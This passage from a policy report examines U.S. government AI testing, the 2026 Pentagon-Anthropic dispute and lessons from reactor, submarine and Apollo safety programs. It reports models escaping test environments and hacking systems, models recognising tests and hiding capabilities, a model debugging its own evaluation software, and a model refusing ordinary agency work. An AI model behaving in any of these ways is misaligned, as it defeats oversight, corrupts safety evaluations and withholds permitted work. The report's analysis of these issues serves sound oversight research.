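The AI race cannot have been the main reason for the cuts, which covered all kinds of weapons and came more than seven months before the AI strategy. Hegseth cited the need for speed, but also cost and an "America First" defense policy. The office may also never have had much say over chatbots bought as commercial services. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on one of the Pentagon's faster routes for buying weapons. Still, the department had far fewer independent testers when it told its staff to field AI within 30 days than it had a year earlier.

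### Private talks about pre-release testing

Outside the Pentagon, the government did more testing in 2026. In May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change from a policy of innovating rapidly, without guardrails, to beat China. The immediate cause was alarm about models that are good at hacking. Officials still believed they were in a race with China, but they now saw untested American models as a national security risk too.

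In June, Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. By the time they finished it, an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests.

On August 4, White House staff went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would get the details. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreement.

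People familiar with the plan described its main terms to reporters. A company can give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. The government keeps the model in a secure environment where even the company's employees have limited access. The framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be excluded, including the Chinese models that most worry U.S. officials.

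Limiting employees' access is promising because a company can cause harm with a model it has not yet released. It would also be one of the few parts of the plan that slow a company down.

It is reasonable to keep the hacking tests themselves secret, since a company could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. It is much harder to justify hiding which models the framework covers, who reviews them and what happens if one fails. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in a post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). A Semafor columnist suspected that the government had little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to evaluate these models well. Both could be right. The White House had still not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework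 for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The framework is also less voluntary than it sounds. Emil Michael, who runs the Pentagon's waiver board, sits on Trump's "super intelligence" task force. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports his threat to use tools such as export controls against companies that do not cooperate with the government.

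A later White House request made the reviewers less independent. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the American government review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "because they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) gives the more practical reason that officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The delay is reasonable if it is short and leaves the British enough time to test before release, since a second group of testers can catch what the first misses.

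In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's testing center, by then renamed to include "Super Intelligence", had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House is also responsible for winning the AI race, so testers who expect a call from there may hesitate to recommend a delay, even though an informal request doesn't change the law.

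### The case for hurrying

The strongest argument for speed is that rivals will not wait. Chinese companies release models only months behind the best American ones, and China's armed forces can use them whatever the Pentagon decides. If a war began while American troops were still using tools from two years earlier, people could die because of the delay. Ordinary procurement is also slow, and nobody benefits when five offices repeat the same security review.

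AI also changes faster than weapons do. If a better model arrives every six months, a three-month test takes up half the time in which the model being tested is the best available. In that case, continuous testing makes more sense than one long test before deployment.

Supporters of a national AI project also argue that a lead over rivals can give developers time for safety work. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known version of this argument. If the leading American developer is six months ahead and discovers a problem that takes two months to fix, it can stop to fix the problem and still be four months ahead. With a lead of only one month, stopping would put the rival in front. Supporters also say that a single government project could end the race among American companies, protect its models from theft better than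 a company can, and let elected leaders order a pause.

This is a serious argument, and *Racing to the Precipice* gives it some support. In the paper's model, a leader that knows it is far ahead chooses more safety.

### The case against

Many of the arguments for hurrying support buying AI faster and testing it earlier, but not having fewer testers. If government testers receive a model 30 days before release and the Pentagon fields it 30 days after release, the testers could have about 60 days to work without missing Hegseth's target. The Pentagon would need enough qualified people to use that time, but its test office has lost most of its civilian staff.

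Fast deployment can also undermine the military advantage it is meant to secure. Kane and Chaudhry argue that this advantage comes more from using a technology widely than from fielding it first. Operators learn not to trust a system whose failures nobody has studied, and work around it. Others may trust it too much because its answers are fluent. In either case, the department would get little of the benefit despite deploying the model on time.

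Talk of a race can also help start one. Chinese analysts read American documents closely. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), which analyzes NSPM-11, appeared less than three weeks after Trump signed the memorandum. When American officials write that they are in an "AI arms race", they give their Chinese counterparts a good argument for a bigger budget and fewer delays. It is hard to know how much this matters, since China had ambitious AI plans long before these documents.

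In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that China would have reason to sabotage a national superintelligence project before it could succeed. The project would need enormous data centers, which are hard to hide. A single secret project would also remove rival companies, whose staff now find faults in one another's models. Government control does not by itself create a reviewer who can stop the work, as the fallout from the Trinity test showed.

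Khlaaf and Myers West object that talk of an AI race lets the people who build AI decide how much risk everyone else should bear, and their objection fits the January memo well. The memo directs staff to take more risk but sets no upper limit, so a reviewer has no written standard to cite when a manager wants to proceed. NSPM-11 partly addresses this by ordering standard test methods, but a method for measuring a fault does not limit how bad the fault may be.

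Another gap in the argument that a lead gives time for safety work is that someone must decide to use the time that way, and the Manhattan Project's leaders did not. Neither Hegseth's memo nor NSPM-11 specifies how far ahead the United States would have to be before agencies should take longer over their tests.

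## Company refusal and staff dissent in AI partnerships, 2025 to 2026

Companies that build AI models know a great deal about how those models fail. A supplier can use that knowledge to press for more caution than its customer wants, as DuPont did when it insisted on a safety margin at Hanford. Since 2025, one of the Pentagon's AI suppliers has openly refused some uses of its model, and the government tried to cut the company off from all federal and military business.

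### The contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, to prototype AI tools for combat, intelligence and logistics. The journalist Jack Poulson explains that these awards, called other transaction agreements, fall outside the ordinary procurement rules and need not appear on the government's public spending website. Details emerged only after a lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records, many heavily redacted.

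Besides selling software, the four companies had agreed to brief officials on their models, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of upcoming models. Google would also lead seminars on responsible AI. In return, the Pentagon could give the companies test data and briefings on missions and threats.

Developers see a new model before anyone else does, so it makes sense to ask them for such forecasts, but they also earn money when the Pentagon buys the model. Heidy Khlaaf, who had already criticized AI companies for deciding how much risk other people should bear, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. Independent testers could correct for it, but Hegseth had ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's test office less than two months before the contracts.

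### What "any lawful use" removes

In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. The term's effect depends on what limits a model already had. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three limits on Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions. Software monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Customers also accept a usage policy that prohibits some applications, including ones for which Claude "is not ready".

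The government version had weaker protection. Its monitoring software only recorded risk scores and could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The company had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy.

An "any lawful use" clause cancels that promise. The training remains, but the supplier can no longer rule out a use on the grounds that the model is not good enough for it.

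Laws rarely specify how well a machine must work before people rely on it. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, so a highly inaccurate weapon would be illegal. But the law sets no maximum error rate for a language model. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is its own directive, which the defense secretary can rewrite.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

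American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's policy for military customers already allowed offensive hacking and analyzing foreign intelligence. In the fall of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told the company to remove all its remaining limits. Anthropic removed most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision.

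Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out autonomous attacks, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei in person that these concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without limits, which would mean treating it as essential to national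 security rather than a danger to it.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump wrote online that Anthropic's "selfishness" was putting American lives at risk, and he ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused the company of "betrayal", announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He also required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, until the department could move to a "more patriotic service". The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in the bombing of Iran despite the ban.

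Neither man's post addressed Amodei's point about reliability. Both men treated his objection as disloyalty, much as people had called Tizard a defeatist for doubting a bombing estimate. Three days earlier, Hegseth had taken a milder tone and called the same concerns understandable, although he had already made his threat by then.

The official justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo Michael wrote on March 2. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

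### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public.

In his memo, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The company gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

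The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other case and in April declined to suspend the designation while it considered the matter. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the supply of AI "during an active military conflict". The court had a fair point about urgency, given the war with Iran, but its decision left the designation in force for months before anyone had tested the reasons for it.

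On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains how much the ruling depended on the word "manipulate." The law covers suppliers that might manipulate a system, which the majority took to mean skillfully controlling it, with or without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

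| | San Francisco, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military purchases for national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Sabotage or manipulation, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused contract terms |
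| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Henderson pointed out that, under the majority's reading, other suppliers become supply-chain risks if they are able and willing to enforce a contract limit that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. A supplier could therefore be excluded for openly refusing as well as for secret sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

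On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request. He noted that the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

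A win may come too late to matter much to the Pentagon. On September 10, Michael said that about 90% of its classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports his view that relying on a single company's model had been a mistake. He was probably right, but having several suppliers does not always protect safety. Operation Warp Speed could pause one vaccine because it had others, but the Pentagon could use its other suppliers to replace the company that objected.

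### The government's case

The government's main argument is about accountability. Voters elect the president, and Congress can question the defense secretary, but nobody elected the head of an AI company. Joel Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor that takes the business and then reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's policies, and he filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon, while 15 supported Anthropic.

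As a practical example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander in the middle of an attack may not have time to call. Having several suppliers with different limits would add to the difficulty, because planners would have to remember which model they could use for which task.

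The appeals court's majority shared the worry that overly constrained models could shut down and cause important operations to fail. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas calling this a "deeply sobering prospect."

The Pentagon also said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesman called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the military had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the limits would have restricted the military little for now. Officials were defending the principle that a supplier should not set such limits.

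These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but much weaker reasons to treat Anthropic as a potential saboteur. No evidence supported the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely. A more realistic worry is that a model will refuse a task because of its training. That happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. The Pentagon evaluates each new version before using it and could test for such refusals, though tests of any supplier's model might miss a rare one.

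### The company's case

Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He argued that some uses are beyond "what today's technology can safely and reliably do", and that a developer is in a good position to know which.

In his memo, Michael disputes part of this, accusing Anthropic's leadership of questioning the use of Claude during active operations. He later said that an unnamed executive had raised the matter with a software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance or about ethics. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

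Anthropic's position was also harder to negotiate because it rested on values as well as reliability. The two sides could settle a question about reliability by agreeing on a test for Claude to pass, but no test could address Amodei's warnings about "AI-enabled totalitarianism" or the company's statement that giving up its limits would contradict its deeply held values.

In October, 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) summarizes their brief. They called the Pentagon's security reasons a pretext because it had announced the penalty on social media before doing the paperwork. They also said a lawful process would have examined the specific risks of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The group is bipartisan, though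 its three most prominent signatories served Democratic presidents, and its point about the missing analysis is sound regardless of party.

Khlaaf's view fits neither side. It worries her that private companies decide on safeguards in war at all, because she sees that as the duty of states. But she also doubts that the military's AI is safe.

### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". He said the agreement reflected the company's bans on domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Observatorio Global UDLAP reports that OpenAI changed the terms after public criticism to rule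 out domestic surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI says its signed agreement forbids mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but it is hard to tell how firm these limits are. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concludes that the wording allows anything the government considers legal. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the army, told The Intercept (2026) that he had no confidence in the wording. Both critics have interests of their own, because The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright and Carson's political group gets part of its money from Anthropic. The February amendment contains a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it.

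The same records include a version of the contract in which OpenAI would supply "mission models" with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to that version. OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase, which the Pentagon had proposed in a draft, and that the final contract omits it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The Pentagon now says the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI, but it had not released the final text when The Intercept published its account in September.

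The records therefore show that the Pentagon asked for such a model, but not that OpenAI agreed to provide one. The request was not necessarily reckless, since a consumer chatbot that declines to discuss airstrikes is useless to a targeting officer. But training a model to refuse less often may also stop it from refusing an illegal or mistaken order. Those refusals don't depend on company staff monitoring how the model is used, as enforcing a usage policy does.

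Google and xAI also agreed to put their models on classified networks. Their released documents contain no oversight section, but this is weak evidence that they asked for less, because the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified work.

### Letters, briefs and a resignation

Some employees objected to partnerships their companies had accepted. About 600 people at Google signed a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject future Pentagon AI partnerships, but Google kept its agreement.

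A similar protest had succeeded in 2018, when thousands of Google employees opposed the company's work on Maven, then a project to analyze drone video. Google let that contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in 2025. The later letter may have failed partly because fewer people signed it, though Google's incentives had also changed. In 2018 it was giving up one modest contract, whereas by 2026 it had rivals ready to take its place and had seen what happened to Anthropic.

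Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026. She supported a role for AI in national security but thought the company had rushed the agreement without settling its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Altman himself admitted to something close to the haste she criticized.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a court brief supporting their competitor Anthropic. In the San Francisco case, 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among those who understand the technology best. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but Lin accepted the point, and trade groups reported that contractors feared similar treatment. The designation could therefore discourage objections at companies it did not name.

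### Who can speak, and to whom

Federal law protects employees of defense contractors who report certain problems, including a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general, the GAO, the officials who manage the contract, or the people at their own company who investigate misconduct. The law does not protect leaks to a newspaper, and intelligence contractors come under separate rules. Congress wrote the law for contracts and grants, and agreements like those of July 2025 are legally neither, so a court might have to decide whether it covers them.

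A worried engineer would also have to show that the problem falls into one of the law's categories. An AI system that picks the wrong targets abroad is dangerous, but it may not count as a danger to "public" safety.

Secrecy narrows the choice further. People may discuss classified work only with those who have clearance and need the information for their jobs. An engineer may therefore be unable to ask a trusted colleague whether a worry is justified, and telling the wrong person can be a crime. Losing a security clearance can end a career in this field, and the Supreme Court held in 1988 that outside bodies generally cannot review the reasons for denying one. OpenAI's February amendment allows it to place engineers with combat commands. These engineers may be best placed to see how the company's models fail in use, but they will probably be among the least free to talk about it.

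A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees of leading AI developers who warn of catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law offers little help to employees worried about military use.

### Safety or permitted use?

Most of this dissent was about what the military should be allowed to do with AI. The Google letter opposed Pentagon work as such, and Kalinowski wanted clearer limits on it.

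Anthropic refused partly for technical reasons. It based its objection to autonomous weapons on the results of training and testing Claude. Its objection to surveillance was also partly technical, because a small error rate matters more when a system watches everyone. A model that wrongly flagged one American in a thousand would flag about 340,000 people.

But Anthropic did not ask for a delay to fix a known fault or say that Claude had failed in a use the company already allowed. No objection of either kind from inside these partnerships appears to have become public. Engineers may have found no serious faults, or they may have fixed any they found during normal work or reported them through classified channels.

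The dispute over which uses are permitted may also have drawn attention away from how well the models perform. After months of emails and two lawsuits, neither side has published a test of whether Claude, or any of the models that replaced it, can choose a target safely.

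## Which safeguards held, and which could work for AI

A published test of whether a model can choose targets safely would be a form of outside review. Earlier programs also tried six other safeguards that might suit AI, and each worked at least partly in some places and failed in others.

| Safeguard | Where it held | Where it failed | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review with published findings | Reactor licensing after 1957; the FDA's two-month rule in 2020 | The Fermi reactor in 1956; the shuttle before Columbia | People see the findings before the decision, and one of them can act |
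| Independent technical authority | Submarines under SUBSAFE | The shuttle program, which granted its own waivers | Written requirements, and a reviewer who does not answer for the schedule |
| Contractor able to insist on a margin | DuPont at Hanford | Thiokol before Challenger; Anthropic in 2026 | The contractor's managers back its engineers, and the customer cannot easily replace it |
| Open technical criticism | The Sunday Soviets; Feynman at Oak Ridge | Churchill's meeting on H2S; Chernobyl | Critics know about the hazard, and fixing it helps the project |
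| Health monitoring | Mayak's staff, partly | Mayak's prisoners; the Techa villages | Somebody measures the people at risk and can move them |
| Numerical risk targets | The check on igniting the atmosphere | Apollo; Mayak's radiation limit | Good data behind the number, and somebody who must act on it |
| Public accident inquiry | Apollo after the fire | Kyshtym; Challenger | The failure is visible, and the remedy comes with authority |

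The last column is a judgment based on a few cases, and some of the successes were easy. DuPont's extra tubes caused a delay of about a week, and the atmospheric calculation didn't delay any factory. SUBSAFE is the strongest entry because the Navy has maintained it for six decades on ships it badly wanted at sea.

Legal power and publicity also seem to work better together. In March 2020 the FDA had the power to refuse hydroxychloroquine but authorized it anyway. NASA's advisory panel could complain to Congress but had no power to stop a launch. When the FDA published its two-month rule that October, it had both legal power and publicity, and the White House gave way.

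### Who can stop an AI release

The developer has the first chance to stop a release. Leading AI companies have published safety frameworks in which they name dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards, or a halt, if a model reaches them. These capability thresholds are AI's nearest equivalent to numerical risk targets.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compared how often frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for new tests. All three based the interval on growth in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI called for new tests after every twofold increase, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice.

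The thresholds were less clear than the testing intervals, and Hastings-Woodhouse found many of them poorly defined. She also pointed out that Anthropic's policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. Such a clause is defensible because a careful company that falls far behind may lose its influence over the technology, but the clause makes the safeguards weakest when the company believes it is losing a race.

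An earlier version of Anthropic's policy acknowledged that showing a model to be safe might require research breakthroughs. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the company took this to imply a commitment to pause if a model's capabilities outpaced Anthropic's ability to show it was safe. That would be a real internal safeguard, but Anthropic wrote the rule and could change it.

The federal government's power is less clear. Trump's June 2026 order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created the voluntary 30-day review. The review period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order states that nothing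 in its section on model releases authorizes a mandatory license or permit.

Yet by the end of that month, officials had held back models from two companies. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The White House then asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and officials approved its customers one at a time. On June 26, Anthropic announced it had permission for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions four days later, after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

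The government can stop a release in practice. It used export law against Anthropic and a request to OpenAI, which chose to comply. But officials acted before they had finished their testing framework, so the companies had no agreed standard to meet. While complying, OpenAI argued that the restriction kept a useful tool from people who defend critical infrastructure. That is a reasonable concern about delay, and a written standard would have given officials a way to weigh it.

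The nearest equivalents to outside review are the pre-release tests run by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute. Neither body can block a model, so their influence depends on who learns of their findings. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that in August the White House had not disclosed even the measures or the starting date for its own testing framework.

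Private auditors may soon join them. On September 29 the White House announced an accord with six developers, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

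*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies later agreed with a task force. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The task force's vice chairs include Emil Michael, who also runs the Pentagon's waiver board.

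Each company will choose its own auditor. NASA's safety offices became much less effective because the programs they checked also paid them, and these auditors could have the same problem. Requiring a company to explain publicly why it is dismissing its auditor would help.

### How AI differs from reactors and rockets

Developers now release new models weeks apart. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a forum post, proposes giving outside testers at least 60 business days (12 weeks) with each model. If a company released a model every month, the testers would always be almost three models behind.

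After a change, SUBSAFE requires workers to redo the evidence only for the systems they opened. An AI model has no such boundary, because retraining can change its behavior in unexpected places. The controls around a model are more like a submarine's pipes, because engineers can list the files and networks the model may reach, test those limits, and repeat the test only when somebody changes them. An independent technical authority would probably work better for these controls than for the model itself.

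Reviewers also have no agreed measure of "safe enough". American nuclear regulators, in Hastings-Woodhouse's example, expect a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Suppose a regulator set a similar limit for an AI agent, at one serious violation in 10,000 tasks. If the agent were exactly at that limit, the chance of seeing no violations in 30,000 test tasks would be

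(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.05

so 30,000 clean results would be good evidence that the true rate is lower. NASA could never fly a rocket that many times, but a computer can run 30,000 short tasks fairly quickly. In this respect AI is easier to test than Apollo was.

The result means little, however, if the test tasks differ from real work or if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell testing from use and may deliberately hide what they can do. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of ordinary tasks, recognizes nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Testers will then see violations in

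0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

of their tests, or one in 1,000, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in the wrong figure. No reactor or O-ring could do this. Testers can partly correct for it by studying records of real use, or by examining the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

Some models also help to build their own tests. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in the forum post, Anthropic acknowledged that engineers short of time had used the model to debug the software that evaluated it, and called this a potential risk. This resembles the position of the NASA safety official who had to assess his own activities before the Columbia accident, although a second team can check a programming error more easily than a manager's judgment.

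That episode also shows how open technical criticism works in AI. Anthropic published the fact, and outsiders criticized it. Companies fairly often publish such facts about commercial models, which customers and rival researchers can try. Few people can try a model on a classified network.

Most of the expertise is inside the companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would place independent examiners there, partly because the Pentagon already stations inspectors in weapons factories. Examiners on site would learn about faults earlier than outsiders would. But company representatives could come to outnumber them, as the shuttle program's representatives eventually outnumbered the safety engineers on NASA's shuttle hazard panel. The proposal would also have federal agencies publish a scale of hazard levels, each with required safeguards, like the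 scales for nuclear facilities and germ laboratories.

A developer could use its expertise to insist on a margin, as DuPont did, but only if the customer needs that developer. Within about ten weeks of Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A margin required of every supplier would be much harder to avoid, because the Pentagon could not escape it by switching suppliers.

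AI failures may also be widespread and hard to see. A sunken submarine or a paralyzed child is hard to miss, but a model that makes a small mistake in millions of files may leave no obvious accident to investigate. AI's closest counterparts to health monitoring are software that monitors for misuse and companies' voluntary incident reports. No standing public body appears to investigate AI accidents routinely, so investigations still depend heavily on what developers disclose.

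Developers have an advantage over the vaccine makers of 1955 when they or their partners control the computers that run their models. Anthropic could withdraw its models in June for this reason, whereas nobody could take back a dose of Cutter's vaccine after a child had received it. Open-weight models are more like the vaccine, since people who have downloaded one can keep using it.

Harm can also start before release. A company may use a new model for its own research, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the model could be stolen or could escape its developers' control during training. A gate only at release would miss these risks. NASA made a similar mistake in 1967. It reserved its emergency precautions for tests it had labeled hazardous, and the fire broke out during a test without that label.

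### A board for a national AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse designed her safeguards for a hypothetical project in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). She took no position on whether that would be wise.

Her central proposal is a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress. The board would vote before training, after the main stage of training, before internal use and before any wider access. A supermajority would have to approve each step. The technical team would first have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe for a particular use. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, whereas Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that a launch was unsafe.

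Technical staff could also stop a training run themselves by instructing a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Staff would have to justify the pause to internal reviewers within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Similarly, any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse the power to pause training, but the saboteur would gain only a short delay.

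For slower disagreements, she borrows a procedure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, would review the case. The objector could stay anonymous, have a representative speak for them, and appeal the result. This procedure would have suited Thomas Baron, whose complaints about Apollo went to the company he was accusing.

The plan meets the main condition for an independent technical authority and most of the conditions for open criticism. It does less for outside review. The reports on dangerous capabilities would go to the board, executive branch officials and two internal teams. If the board gave in to pressure, the public might not find out for years.

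Hastings-Woodhouse believes nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A board that followed its rules might therefore have to refuse approval repeatedly while officials warned that a rival was catching up. The Atomic Energy Commission faced a milder version of this choice over the Fermi reactor and issued a conditional permit.

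She does address a gap in the Manhattan Project. In her proposal, a separate division would track rival countries' progress, and leaders would keep the option of abandoning the race. This could prevent a repeat of 1944, when evidence that Germany had no bomb changed almost nothing, but only if leaders decide in advance what evidence should make them slow down.

The forum post on Apollo also proposes an independent body that can halt progress, and compares it to a flight director. That is a poor model because flight directors could end a mission under way, but the managers responsible for reaching the Moon decided whether to launch it. The post's claim that Apollo skipped no step is also wrong, since NASA sent Apollo 8 to the Moon before testing the lunar module with a crew.

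### The bills in Congress

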